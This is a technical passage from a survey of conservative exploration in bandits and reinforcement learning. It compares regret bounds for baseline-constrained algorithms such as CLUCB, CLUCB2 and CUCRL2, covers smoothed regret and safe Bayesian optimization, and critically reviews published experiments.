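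This change helps only when there are enough features. In the earlier example with two kinds of page, 123 past plays, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the new margin is 41 and CLUCB's is 35. With 20 features and a similar pattern of plays, CLUCB's margin would be about 87, while the new one would still be 41. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* states that the new test is not always tighter and that its theory shows no improvement in the order of regret.

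The proven penalty for CLUCB2 (Garcelon et al.) is larger than CLUCB's when the baseline's gap Δ₀ is clearly above zero, because its denominator is (αμ₀)² instead of αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀). Yang and colleagues list both algorithms with the smaller penalty, but the published theorem for CLUCB2 does not support this. The table compares the linear bounds for five features, μ₀ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

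| Result | Reward under the constraint | Added regret | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUCB | Expected, with high probability | d²Δ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)] | 333 | 800 |
| CLUCB2 of Garcelon et al. | Expected, with high probability | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀)² | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| GenCB, linear version | Received, with certainty | d²Δ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)] | 333 | 800 |
| Lower bound of Yang and colleagues | Expected, with high probability | d²Δ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)] | 333 | 800 |

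Du and colleagues summarize these penalties as d²/α for CLUCB and GenCB and d²/α² for CLUCB2 of Garcelon et al. This summary is accurate when the baseline's gap is fixed, but not when the gap is sometimes zero, because CLUCB's bound then also grows as 1/α².

### Adversarial rewards

Wu and colleagues also consider an opponent who chooses the alternatives' rewards while the baseline always gives a reward of μ₀. Their learner follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm whenever GenCB's test is satisfied and plays the baseline otherwise, so the constraint on received rewards always holds.

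Let R(t) be a bound on the bandit algorithm's regret that holds at every round t with high probability. The baseline is one of the actions available to that algorithm, so the learner can never be more than R(t) behind it. At the last round τ in which the test fails, this gives

αμ₀τ ≤ R(τ) + μ₀.

When R(t) is of order √(Kt), τ is at most of order K/(αμ₀)². The proof counts each round up to τ as a possible loss of 1, so the penalty is of the same order. With K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, K/(αμ₀)² is 1,600, compared with 80 for the stochastic problem. The full bound also includes a factor of 49 and a squared logarithm. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 65 million, far more than the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds.

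In a stochastic problem, the number of baseline rounds can also reach K/(αμ₀)², but only if the baseline is very close to optimal, so each of those rounds loses very little. An opponent can cause that many baseline rounds and make each one lose more. It can set the alternatives' rewards slightly below μ₀ while the learner is exploring, which uses up the budget, and then raise one alternative's reward to 1 while the learner plays the baseline.

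Wu and colleagues ask whether the larger penalty comes from their algorithm, a loose proof, or the problem itself. A loose proof is not the main reason if the opponent can observe past rounds. Such an opponent knows the learner's past rewards, so it can tell when the test will fail and time its high rewards exactly. This produces regret of order K/(αμ₀)² for standard bandit algorithms that treat all actions alike.

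A different algorithm can do better if the constraint only has to hold in expectation. One example is Lattimore's adversarial algorithm, which gives the baseline a larger starting weight. With K + 1 actions and a learning rate η, its expected regret to an action with starting weight w is, at every round t, at most

η(K + 1)t/2 + ln(1/w)/η.

Setting η = αμ₀/(K + 1) makes the first term αμ₀t/2. If the baseline's starting weight is close enough to 1, the second term is at most αμ₀/2. Expected baseline regret then never exceeds αμ₀t, so the constraint holds in expectation in every round.

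With K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, the baseline starts with a weight of 0.99975 and each alternative with 0.0000625. Over 10,000 rounds, regret to any alternative is at most 250 + 968 = 1,218, whereas always playing the baseline could incur regret of 5,000. In a longer run, the learner can switch to an ordinary algorithm once the allowance is large enough to cover that algorithm's regret, which takes order K/(αμ₀)² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The penalty is then of order K/(αμ₀), again up to a logarithmic factor, as in the stochastic problem.

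Adversarial rewards therefore don't by themselves require the larger penalty. It may still be necessary when the constraint applies to received rewards and must hold in every run, since Lattimore's algorithm could violate that constraint through bad luck. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, DUET, doesn't resolve this case either, because its guarantee also holds only in expectation.

### Decisions that affect later choices

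In a bandit problem, an action affects only the current reward, but in many other problems it also changes what happens next. For example, a shop that orders too little stock this month may have nothing to sell next month. Reinforcement learning usually models such problems as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

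*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that in reinforcement learning, returning to the baseline no longer guarantees its usual reward. If exploration has emptied the shop's shelves, the old ordering policy will also do badly for a while. Even an action with a high immediate reward can leave the learner in a state from which it cannot meet the constraint.

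The constraint itself is therefore harder to define. Comparing received rewards doesn't work when both the rewards and the baseline's results are random, because even the optimal policy can fall behind by chance. Allowing for this randomness would add a term of order √t. Comparing long-run averages ignores the time a policy takes to reach its average. Averaging over all possible runs of the learning algorithm would be reasonable, but the learner sees only one run and can't estimate that average accurately.

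Garcelon and colleagues instead compare the expected total reward of the policies the learner has actually chosen with that of following the baseline from the start. This resembles the use of mean rewards in the stochastic bandit problem, and the constraint again holds with high probability.

#### Problems with fixed-length episodes

The constraint is simplest when the process returns to the same starting state after every H steps. Each such episode is like one round of a bandit problem, with a whole policy as the action. If V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in an episode, the constraint after k episodes is

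V(π₁) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)k·V(baseline).

The learner estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its data and uses these estimates to compute a lower bound on the value of each policy it has used and of the policy it now prefers. If the sum of these lower bounds is high enough, it follows the preferred policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline for the whole episode.

The method of Yang and colleagues also applies here. With S states, A actions and T episodes, unconstrained regret is at least of order √(H³SAT), so ξ² is H³SA. Writing μ₀ for the baseline's value per episode and Δ₀ for its gap, they prove that the constraint adds regret of order

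H³SAΔ₀/[αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)],

with matching upper and lower bounds apart from logarithms. The earlier upper bound of Garcelon and colleagues had H⁵S²A in place of H³SA. For ten states and episodes of 20 steps, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 4,000.

When a problem has too many states to list, a low-rank model can describe each state and action by d features, with rewards and transition probabilities linear in those features. The lower bound then has H³d² in place of H³SA, and the upper bound has H⁴d³. The upper bound is larger by a factor of Hd because the unconstrained algorithm that Yang and colleagues build on has regret above the known minimum.

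#### Problems that never restart

Without a restart, the learner has to account for the state where each policy starts. The expected reward from following a policy for n steps is about n times the policy's long-run average reward per step, called its gain. The starting and final states can change this total by at most an amount called the span.

CUCRL2, the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, follows each chosen policy for a stretch of steps. Before each stretch, it performs the following test:

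1. It computes the policy that would have the highest gain under the most favourable model consistent with the data.
2. For every earlier stretch, it multiplies the policy's lowest plausible gain by the number of steps and subtracts the span.
3. It subtracts (1 − α) times the baseline's gain for all those steps, and one further span for the baseline.
4. If the new policy might earn less than the constraint requires, it also subtracts the largest loss possible in the coming stretch. To keep that loss limited, a stretch can be at most one step longer than the previous one.
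5. It follows the new policy if the result is at least zero, and the baseline otherwise.

The published formula leaves out the factor (1 − α) for the earlier stretches. With the formula as written, baseline steps would never add to the budget, so the learner could never leave the baseline. The regret proof uses the correct factor.

Because the spans are subtracted, even returning to the baseline lowers the budget at first. In a stock-ordering problem from the paper, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 per month and a span of 0.651. With α = 0.1, each baseline month adds 0.0565 to the budget, so a stretch on the baseline takes twelve months to make up for the span.

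Garcelon and colleagues bound the number of baseline steps by order √T/(αg), where g is the baseline's gain. They say their regret matches the unconstrained algorithm's because both grow as √T. But the bound on baseline steps also grows as 1/α, so halving α doubles this part of the penalty, as it does for BudgetFirst. In a bandit problem, the constraint's effect on the bound does not grow with √T.

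This difference may come from the proof. By step t, the spans and estimation errors in the test add up to order √t, while the allowance αgt grows linearly in t. The test should therefore always pass after a number of steps that depends on T only through logarithms. But the proof uses the values of some errors at the final step T, even though the last baseline stretch may have ended long before. Using their values at that stretch would apparently give a number of baseline steps of order 1/(αg)², multiplied by logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

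The analysis also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. Its bounds depend on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. The unconstrained algorithm's bound depends only on the time the fastest policy takes, which can be far shorter. The extra dependence arises because the learner has to find a lower bound on the reward of every policy it has used, including slow ones. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative learner can avoid this dependence.

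All these algorithms let the learner use reward saved from good episodes to offset losses from later exploration. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to each episode separately, which prevents this, much as the per-round constraint does in bandit problems.

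## Whether to compare the learner with smooth policies or arbitrary ones

Most of the regret bounds so far compare the learner with the best of a few separate actions, or assume that rewards are linear in known features. Many decisions fit neither case. For example, a shop can set any price within a range, and its revenue may follow a curve of unknown shape. The guarantees a learner can achieve in such a problem depend heavily on the policies it is compared with.

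An arbitrary comparator policy may choose any action in any context. Suppose a website has M types of visitor and K pages. The policy can pick a different page for each type, so results from one type give no information about the best page for another. The learner faces M separate bandit problems, and its regret over T visits is of order √(KMT). With K = 4 and T = 10,000, √(KMT) is 2,000 for 100 types. For 2,500 types it is 10,000, which is as large as T, so the bound guarantees nothing.

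### Two meanings of "smooth"

Smoothness makes these problems easier, but researchers use the word in two senses. It can describe rewards that change little between similar contexts or actions. The usual form is the Lipschitz condition,

|μ(a) − μ(a′)| ≤ L·|a − a′|,

where L is a constant. If L = 1, the mean rewards at prices of 0.50 and 0.52 differ by at most 0.02, so a trial of one price is also informative about the other. Policies can be smooth in the same sense, if they choose similar actions for similar visitors.

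"Smooth" can also describe a comparator that spreads its choices over many actions instead of always picking one. For example, it might draw a price at random between 0.45 and 0.55. This definition requires no assumptions about the rewards, which may even jump within that range.

When rewards are smooth, one trial can inform many decisions. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (Gur, Momeni and Wager, 2019) gives the example of Netflix choosing between two images to advertise a film. The better image depends on whether the viewer prefers romances or comedies. If the chance of a click changes steadily with that preference, data from any viewer help locate the point where the better image switches. If it changes abruptly, only data from viewers near that point help, and Netflix has to experiment much more.

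The assumption may be false. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) points out that a small change to a computer system can have a large effect when its resources are almost fully used. A small change in price can also have a large effect, because a buyer who will pay up to 0.60 buys nothing at 0.61. An arbitrary class of policies avoids this risk because it does not exclude the best policy by assumption. But that policy may be impossible to find when the range of actions is continuous.

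### Smoothed regret

Krishnamurthy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which every action a between 0 and 1 has a loss of 0.25 + 1.5·|a − 0.5|, except for a single action with a loss of 0.1. No learner can expect to find that action by trial and error, so regret against it grows in proportion to T.

Smoothed regret solves this by weakening the comparator. Each action a that a policy would choose is replaced with a random draw from the interval between a − h and a + h, where h is called the bandwidth. The learner is then compared with the best policy after this change. The isolated point no longer matters, because a random draw almost never hits it. The best smoothed action is centred on 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.25 + 0.75h.

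For a finite set of N policies, the best possible smoothed regret is of order √(T·ln N/h), whatever the shape of the costs. The usual bound for K separate actions has K in place of 1/h, so 1/h acts as the effective number of actions. The learner can achieve this regret because each trial gives information about every smoothed action whose interval contains the action tried.

A narrower interval makes the comparator better but harder to match. The table shows this for the example above with T = 10,000, omitting constants and logarithms. The second column gives the comparator's extra loss over always playing 0.5.

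| Bandwidth h | Comparator's extra cost | Smoothed regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 750 | 316 | 1,066 |
| 0.035 | 263 | 535 | 798 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,075 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 3,162 | 3,170 |

The best bandwidth depends on the costs, which the learner doesn't know in advance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can achieve √(T/h) for every h. One of the best rates achievable for all h is √T/h. For T = 10,000 and h = 0.01, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000. To keep its regret low against a wide interval, a learner has to forgo the trials it would need to find a much narrower interval with lower costs.

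The computing time of their algorithms also grows with the number of policies. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2020) introduced a faster method, CATS, which works with standard prediction methods. In *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, Zhu and Mineiro (2022) state that the regret of CATS is of order T^(2/3), and they reduce this to order √T.

Zhu and Mineiro also strengthen the comparator. It can use any distribution over actions that gives no action, or group of actions, more than 1/h times its probability under a base distribution. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, the base distribution is uniform and h = 0.01. The comparator can then give each page a probability of at most 0.1, so its best choice for each visitor is to pick uniformly at random from the ten best pages. Those pages need not resemble each other, because smoothness here only requires the comparator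 to spread its choices and doesn't depend on any distance between actions.

Their algorithm, SmoothIGW, extends inverse-gap weighting to very large sets of actions. In each round it takes the following steps:

1. It finds the action z with the lowest predicted cost ŷ(z).
2. It draws a random action a from the base distribution.
3. It plays a with probability 1/(1 + hγ[ŷ(a) − ŷ(z)]), where γ controls exploration, and otherwise plays z.

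With h = 0.1 and γ = 100, the learner plays a randomly drawn action half the time if its predicted cost is 0.1 above the lowest, and a sixth of the time if it is 0.5 above. The smoothed regret is at most √(4T·Reg(T)/h), where Reg(T) is the regret of the prediction method. This bound assumes that the true cost function belongs to the class the method can learn.

### A baseline that smoothing leaves out

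A smoothed comparator can be worse than the baseline. Suppose every buyer will pay up to 0.60 and the shop already charges that price. With h = 0.1, the best smoothed price is a random draw between 0.40 and 0.60, which earns 0.50 on average. Any higher interval includes prices at which nobody buys. A learner that only matched this comparator would earn 17% less than the baseline, which violates the fraction constraint with α = 0.1.

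The choice of comparators matters because engineers may have tuned a baseline for years, and it may work well only at one precise setting. The choice also affects the proofs. BudgetFirst is safe because its regret to the best action is at least as large as its regret to the baseline, but this no longer follows if the comparators leave out the baseline.

Under Zhu and Mineiro's definition, a single-action baseline can be made a smoothed policy by giving it probability h in the base distribution. A comparator that always plays the baseline then gives it exactly 1/h times its base probability, which the definition permits, so the regret bound applies to the baseline too. The other actions share the remaining probability, 1 − h, so for small h the other comparators hardly change.

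### Lipschitz rewards under the fraction constraint

When rewards are Lipschitz, the learner can use a method designed for finitely many actions by trying only actions on an evenly spaced grid. The following example applies the finite-action theorem for Conservative UCB to such a grid. Wu and colleagues did not state a result for continuous actions.

Suppose the shop can charge any price between 0 and 1, and L = 1. It tests K evenly spaced prices and keeps its current price as a separate baseline. Some price on the grid is within 1/(2K) of the best one, so restricting the choice loses at most T/(2K) over the whole run. Learning which grid price is best costs about √(KT). The two are of the same order when K is about T^(1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this rate is optimal for Lipschitz rewards. The constraint adds K/(αμ₀), or

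T^(1/3)/(αμ₀).

For T = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the grid has 100 prices. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 10,000 without the constraint, and the constraint adds 2,000. The constraint's share of the regret shrinks in longer runs, because the regret it adds grows as T^(1/3) while the rest grows as T^(2/3).

The logarithms change this comparison at realistic horizons. With δ = 1/T, the factor L in Conservative UCB's theorem (a logarithm, not the Lipschitz constant) is about 120. The theorem multiplies the constraint's term by L but the learning term by only √L, which makes them about 239,000 and 109,000 respectively, so the constraint appears to add more regret than learning does. Always playing the baseline would lose at most 500,000.

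The grid should be coarser when the constraint is stricter, because each extra price needs its own trials. With α = 0.002, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner using a grid of 100 prices loses about 120,000 in total, of which 100,000 comes from the constraint. With 32 prices it loses about 69,000, because it needs much less budget to test them, even though they are further from the best price.

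The safety of this method does not depend on the Lipschitz condition, because Conservative UCB calculates a separate confidence interval for each price on the grid and doesn't assume that neighbouring prices earn similar amounts. If the Lipschitz constant were 10 instead of 1, the grid could lose up to 50,000 instead of 5,000, but the constraint would still hold with the same probability.

### When the smoothness is unknown

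Gur and colleagues study what happens when a learner doesn't know how quickly rewards change with the context. They measure smoothness by an exponent q. For q up to 1, the rewards f satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|^q

for any two contexts x and x′. The Lipschitz condition has q = 1, and a lower q allows more abrupt changes.

They examine an existing algorithm that sorts similar contexts into groups and drops an action from a group once it appears worse there. The table gives the algorithm's worst-case regret with two actions and a one-dimensional context, when the two actions' rewards are close in only a small share of contexts. The last column leaves out constants.

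| Actual q | Assumed q | Order of regret | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1 | T | 1,000,000 |

Overestimating how smooth the rewards are is far worse than underestimating it, which leads to unnecessary exploration. A learner that overestimates smoothness may drop an action from a whole group of contexts because, under the assumed smoothness, the action can't be best for any of them. If the rewards are rougher, the action may still be best for some of those contexts, but the learner never tries it there again.

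Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021) prove that a learner can't always estimate the smoothness as it goes along, though doing so would help. Their proof compares a smooth problem with a rougher one that differs only in a narrow band of contexts, where a normally inferior action becomes the better one. A learner that performs optimally on the smooth problem rarely plays that action, so it collects too little data in the band to notice the difference. Their *Online Companion* shows that, on the rougher problem, such a learner has a chance of at least 1/(4e), or about 9%, of playing the better action too rarely in the band.

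The extra regret from not knowing the smoothness can be moderate. In one of their examples, a learner that is optimal for rewards with q = 2 (a smoother class with its own definition) must have regret of at least order T^(2/5) on some Lipschitz problems, where T^(1/3) is possible. For T = 1,000,000, T^(2/5) is about 251 and T^(1/3) is 100. Krishnamurthy and colleagues find a similar increase for continuous actions. When the Lipschitz constant L is unknown, one of the best achievable rates is T^(2/3)·√L, compared with T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) when it is known. With L = 64, not knowing it doubles the bound.

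Gur and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming self-similarity, meaning that rewards are about as rough on a small scale as on a large one. The learner can then estimate the smoothness from broad patterns in the data, and its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best rate possible when the smoothness is known. The assumption rules out problems that look smooth everywhere except in one narrow band.

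### Wrong smoothness in a safety test

Smoothness could also make a safety test less conservative. Suppose the baseline price is 0.50 and earns 0.5 per round, α = 0.1 and L = 1. Every price within 0.05 of the baseline must earn at least 0.45, so the learner can try any of them immediately, even under the per-round constraint. Conservative UCB would need nine baseline rounds before its first trial.

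If the true Lipschitz constant is 4, a price of 0.55 may earn only 0.3. A learner that tries this price in the first round would then violate the constraint, and discovering the mistake later wouldn't undo the violation. Assuming too large a constant is safe, but it reduces the permitted step. With L = 4, the learner could move only 0.0125 from the baseline.

Research on safe Bayesian optimization provides experimental evidence of this danger. These methods search for good settings of a system, such as a robot's controller, and try only settings predicted to stay above a safety threshold. Many, including SafeOpt, use a kernel, a formula for how strongly the results of two settings should be related. Their confidence intervals depend on an upper bound on the norm of the function from settings to results. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply under the kernel. *PACSBO* (2024)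 explains that too high a bound makes the method overly cautious, while too low a bound can lead to unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

Engineers have no reliable way to choose this bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports no practical example of anyone deriving it from realistic prior knowledge, and proposes a method, LoSBO, whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant instead. That constant is easier to interpret, since it is the most the result can change per unit change in the setting. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that the constant is also hard to estimate. That paper's method deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a proof of safety.

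Such estimates need assumptions of their own. Gur and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Low, who proved that confidence bands cannot in general adapt to unknown smoothness. Bands that become as narrow as possible for smooth functions fail for some rougher ones. The problem is harder for a conservative learner, which must explore to discover that rewards are rough but needs a safety test before it can explore.

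Under the fraction constraint, the learner can avoid this problem by using smoothness only to choose which actions to explore and leaving it out of the safety test. A wrong assumption then reduces reward but doesn't break the constraint. However, the learner must play the baseline in more rounds. This approach isn't possible under the per-round constraint, because the safety test there always needs some assumption that links new actions to the baseline.

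### Open questions about smooth rewards

Gur and colleagues prove that for some pairs of smoothness levels a learner cannot adapt without extra assumptions, but they leave open whether it can for any other pairs. Deb and colleagues prove a regret bound for C-SquareCB that covers only a finite number of actions. They say that a straightforward extension to infinitely many actions would have regret that depends on the dimension of the action space.

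*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner with Lipschitz rewards that can fall back on a safe action. According to the paper, no known earlier work on contextual bandits combined Lipschitz rewards with sensitivity to risk. It describes existing risk-sensitive methods as either linear or without contexts, and cites the work of Wu and colleagues as an example of the latter.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) covers related safe methods for kernel-based rewards, and *Safety by Design* (2026) covers them for continuous actions and limits on realized costs. SafeOpt and similar methods don't let the learner use reward saved from earlier rounds.

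When the comparator is smoothed, the fraction constraint must add regret of at least order 1/(hαμ₀) in the worst case. This follows from the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that any problem with K separate actions can be written as a continuous one with h = 1/(2K), by dividing the range into K pieces with constant rewards. For h = 0.01, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, 1/(hαμ₀) is 2,000.

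A matching upper bound seems within reach. Yang and colleagues' argument for separate actions requires a learning algorithm whose regret, with high probability, stays below C√s for every number of trials s. A smoothed algorithm with C² of order 1/h would give a penalty of order 1/(hαμ₀) if its comparators include the baseline. However, the main theorem for SmoothIGW bounds only expected regret for a fixed T, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

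## Whether experiments bear out the guarantees

In published tests, conservative algorithms satisfy the baseline constraint, and given enough rounds, their regret per round approaches that of an unconstrained learner. All the tests described in this section used simulated rewards or stored data rather than live users. The table lists the main designs.

| Test | Actions | Baseline | α | Rounds | Runs |
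|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | Second best | 0 to 1, then 0.1 | 10,000, then varied | About 4,000 per point |
| Kazerouni and colleagues | 100, with 4 features | Tenth best | Several values | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Garcelon and colleagues, simulation | 10 | Fourth best | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 40 on each of 70 problems |
| Garcelon and colleagues, joke ratings | 40, with 35 features | Tenth best | 0.01 | 100,000 | 5 for each of 100 users |
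| Deb and colleagues | One per class | One fixed class | 0.02 to 0.1 for violations | 5,000 | 10 for regret, 100 for violations |
| Cheng | 32 new ones each round, with 5 features | One fixed action | 0.05 | 200 | 256 in each of 36 settings |

In all six, the baseline plays the same action in every round, so none of them tests a baseline that adapts to each visitor, as many companies' existing policies do.

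### The first simulations

Wu and colleagues used a baseline with a mean of 0.5 and four alternatives, one with a mean of 0.6 and three with means of 0.4. Conservative UCB's regret rose as α decreased. With α fixed at 0.1, its average regret per round came close to UCB's in long runs. Knowing the baseline's mean in advance made fairly little difference.

Unbalanced MOSS, which limits the shortfall only at the final round, had very low regret. Wu and colleagues state that it broke the constraint in early rounds, but both of their graphs plot regret, so the graphs don't show how often this happened or how large the shortfall was.

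With α = 0.1, these five actions pose little risk of violating the constraint, which requires 0.45 per round. A learner that tried all five equally often would earn 0.46, but Conservative UCB doesn't have this information. If the observed averages equal the true means, the lower bounds of all four alternatives stay at 0 until about round 3,600 with the simpler confidence intervals, or round 1,300 with the narrower ones. Until then, the learner plays the baseline in nine rounds out of ten. The test is therefore better at measuring the reward lost through caution than the benefit of being cautious.

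The simulation in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* was riskier for an unconstrained learner. Kazerouni and colleagues drew the features of 100 actions at random, kept only positive mean rewards, and used the tenth-best action as the baseline. If they discarded the actions with negative means, an action picked at random would earn on average about half as much as the baseline. Linear UCB broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB never broke it at any α they tried.

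CLUCB satisfied the constraint in those rounds partly by exploring very little. At first it played the baseline, so its regret per round stayed constant. Its performance then moved towards that of linear UCB, sooner for larger values of α. The test also did not cover CLUCB's main addition to Conservative UCB, which is handling changes in the context and the baseline's reward, because every round offered the same 100 actions with the same features.

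### Where the extra regret came from

As described earlier, loose estimates of the budget caused most of Conservative UCB's extra regret in one simulation. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon and colleagues also measured how much regret each of their two changes removed.

The experiments used 70 problems, each with ten actions whose mean rewards lay between 0.25 and 0.75. The reported results are for the problem on which the proposed method had the smallest advantage. Estimating past reward from the rewards received cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%. Choosing the most promising action that passed the safety test, instead of returning to the baseline, cut it by 12%. The two changes together cut it by more than 51%. Because these results come from the least favourable problem, they are stronger evidence than results from a single hand-picked example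 would be.

In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, changing how the learner chooses actions mattered more than changing how it estimates past reward. In the least favourable of 70 cases, the new way of choosing actions cut CLUCB's regret by 38%, while the new estimate added almost nothing. On average over the 70 cases, both changes helped. In a separate test with the third-best action as the baseline, the learner played an action that was neither the baseline nor linear UCB's choice in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB's rule would have required the baseline in those rounds.

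Garcelon and colleagues also varied the time between checks, using 15 spacings from 1 to 20,000 rounds. Regret approached UCB's as the checks became rarer, which their theory predicts. A small difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the learner still rejected some actions based on cautious estimates.

In the reported experiments, the algorithms with a constraint in every round never broke it, whereas UCB fell far below it early on. For the joke ratings, the graph shows only the budget averaged over all users and runs, so it can't confirm a guarantee meant to hold in nearly every run.

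### Tests on stored data

Real data could test whether the theory's assumptions hold outside a simulation, but most records of past decisions include only the reward of the action taken. If Zonlex has always shown its old page, its records don't show how visitors would respond to a new one. A replay could score only the rounds in which the learner also chose the old page, so any learner would seem to match the baseline. Researchers therefore look for data sets with a result for every action.

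Garcelon and colleagues used Jester, a collection of joke ratings from 73,421 users. They kept 40 jokes and the 19,181 users (about 26%) who had rated all of them. Users who rated all 40 may differ from those who didn't, so this subset may not represent Jester's users as a whole.

In this test, Garcelon and colleagues fitted a linear model to the ratings and generated each reward from the model's prediction plus normal noise. The learner therefore never received an actual rating, and the linear model was exactly right by construction. The test was meant to represent a new user whose tastes were unknown, but that user's ratings had helped to fit the features of the jokes. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, so the simulated user was told each joke 2,500 times on average.

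With α = 0.01, Garcelon et al.'s CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The improvement therefore isn't limited to randomly drawn features, but we can infer little from this about how either method would perform with people whose ratings don't follow the model.

Deb and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2025, because their rewards did not come from a model the learner assumed. They converted six classification data sets into bandit problems. For each example, the learner picks a class and incurs a loss of 0.01 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The data set includes the correct class for each example, so the evaluator knows the loss for every choice.

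C-SquareCB and C-FastCB, which used small neural networks, had lower regret than CLUCB on all six data sets. Deb and colleagues also compared constraint violations on four of the sets and report that both algorithms maintained the constraint. That comparison included versions of their own algorithms without a safety test, but not CLUCB, so it doesn't show whether CLUCB violates the constraint when rewards aren't linear, which is when its guarantee could fail.

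The baseline in these tests was weak. It always picked the same class, so with ten equally common classes it would be right a tenth of the time, no better than guessing. Its average cost would be 0.901. With α = 0.1, the learner's average cost could be as high as 0.991, so it could be wrong about 99% of the time in the long run. The constraint is strict only at the start. If the baseline happens to be right in the first round, a mistake by the learner in that round would violate the constraint.

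The experiments may also have given the learner information that a company would not have. A company usually knows how often its policy succeeds, but not whether it will succeed with the next visitor. The published safety test uses the baseline's expected cost in each round, which for a labelled example reveals whether the baseline's class is correct. If the experiments followed this test, the learner was more likely to return to the baseline in the rounds where the baseline was right.

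The published safety margin also seems too large to produce the reported results with a small α. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and the prediction method has the smallest regret the theory allows. Even a learner that was right every time could then make only a few hundred of its own choices in 5,000 rounds. Deb and colleagues report that regret grew more and more slowly, which would be very unlikely with so few choices. The regret tests therefore probably used a larger α or a smaller margin.

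Deb and colleagues tuned each algorithm by trying several settings. For C-SquareCB they tried seven levels of exploration and three step sizes for training the network. This is standard practice on stored data, where a bad run does no harm. A company could not tune this way with real customers, because losses from the trial runs would also count against the baseline constraint.

### When the learner knows only the baseline

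Cheng (2026) tested how much a learner gains from directly bounding the difference between an action and the baseline. The baseline's mean was always 1, which the learner didn't know, and each candidate's mean was within 0.09, 0.24 or 0.48 of that, depending on the setting. Each run began with 20 past observations, either of various actions or of the baseline alone.

The large reductions in fallback described earlier came from the varied history. With data on the baseline alone, bounding the difference reduced fallback only from 94.1% to 91.8%. The learner can't find out which new actions are good from more observations of the baseline. Adding refresh, which recalculates the whole balance from current data, cut fallback to 12.1%, or about 24 of the 200 rounds.

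The next table shows the average reward as a multiple of the baseline's, at the higher of two noise levels and with no starting reserve. The column for separate bounds uses the approach of Kazerouni et al.'s CLUCB2, but lets the learner choose any action that passes the safety test.

| Past data | Largest difference from the baseline | Direct bound | Direct bound with refresh | Separate bounds | No constraint |
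|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 1.056 | 1.061 | 1.012 | 1.061 |
| Varied | 0.48 | 1.218 | 1.358 | 1.175 | 1.377 |
| Baseline only | 0.09 | 1.001 | 1.019 | 1.001 | 1.027 |
| Baseline only | 0.48 | 1.003 | 1.198 | 1.065 | 1.350 |

The last two rows correspond to a company that has used a single policy for years. In both, a learner with the direct bound but no refresh gained almost nothing over the baseline. In the last row, it did worse than a learner with separate bounds, which recalculates its past balance. A larger starting reserve reduced the problem but did not remove it. With varied data and low noise, refresh made no visible difference, because the learner with the direct bound alone already earned about as much as the unconstrained learner.

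Cheng's results also qualify the earlier finding about the choice of action. With separate bounds and baseline-only data, allowing any action that passed the test reduced fallback from 83.8% to 80.0%, but the average reward fell slightly, from 1.0025 to 1.0011 times the baseline's. An action that is safe to try now may provide less useful data than the one the learner would have waited for. Runs of 200 rounds may also be too short to show the benefit that Garcelon and colleagues found.

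None of the constrained learners broke the constraint in any setting. In the third row of the table, the unconstrained learner broke it in 16.4% of runs. Its first choice was arbitrary, and about 17% of the candidates had a mean below the required 0.95, so a single unlucky first choice could explain nearly all the violations. That choice would leave the learner at most 0.04 below the requirement, so the constraint prevented frequent but very small losses in this setting.

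### What a record without violations proves

A learner that always plays the baseline never violates the constraint, so a lack of violations means little unless the learner also explores. Cheng's figures let readers check this by showing how often the learner falls back to the baseline, alongside its reward. A learner that falls back in 92% of rounds and one that falls back in 12% can't be told apart by their violations, since both have none.

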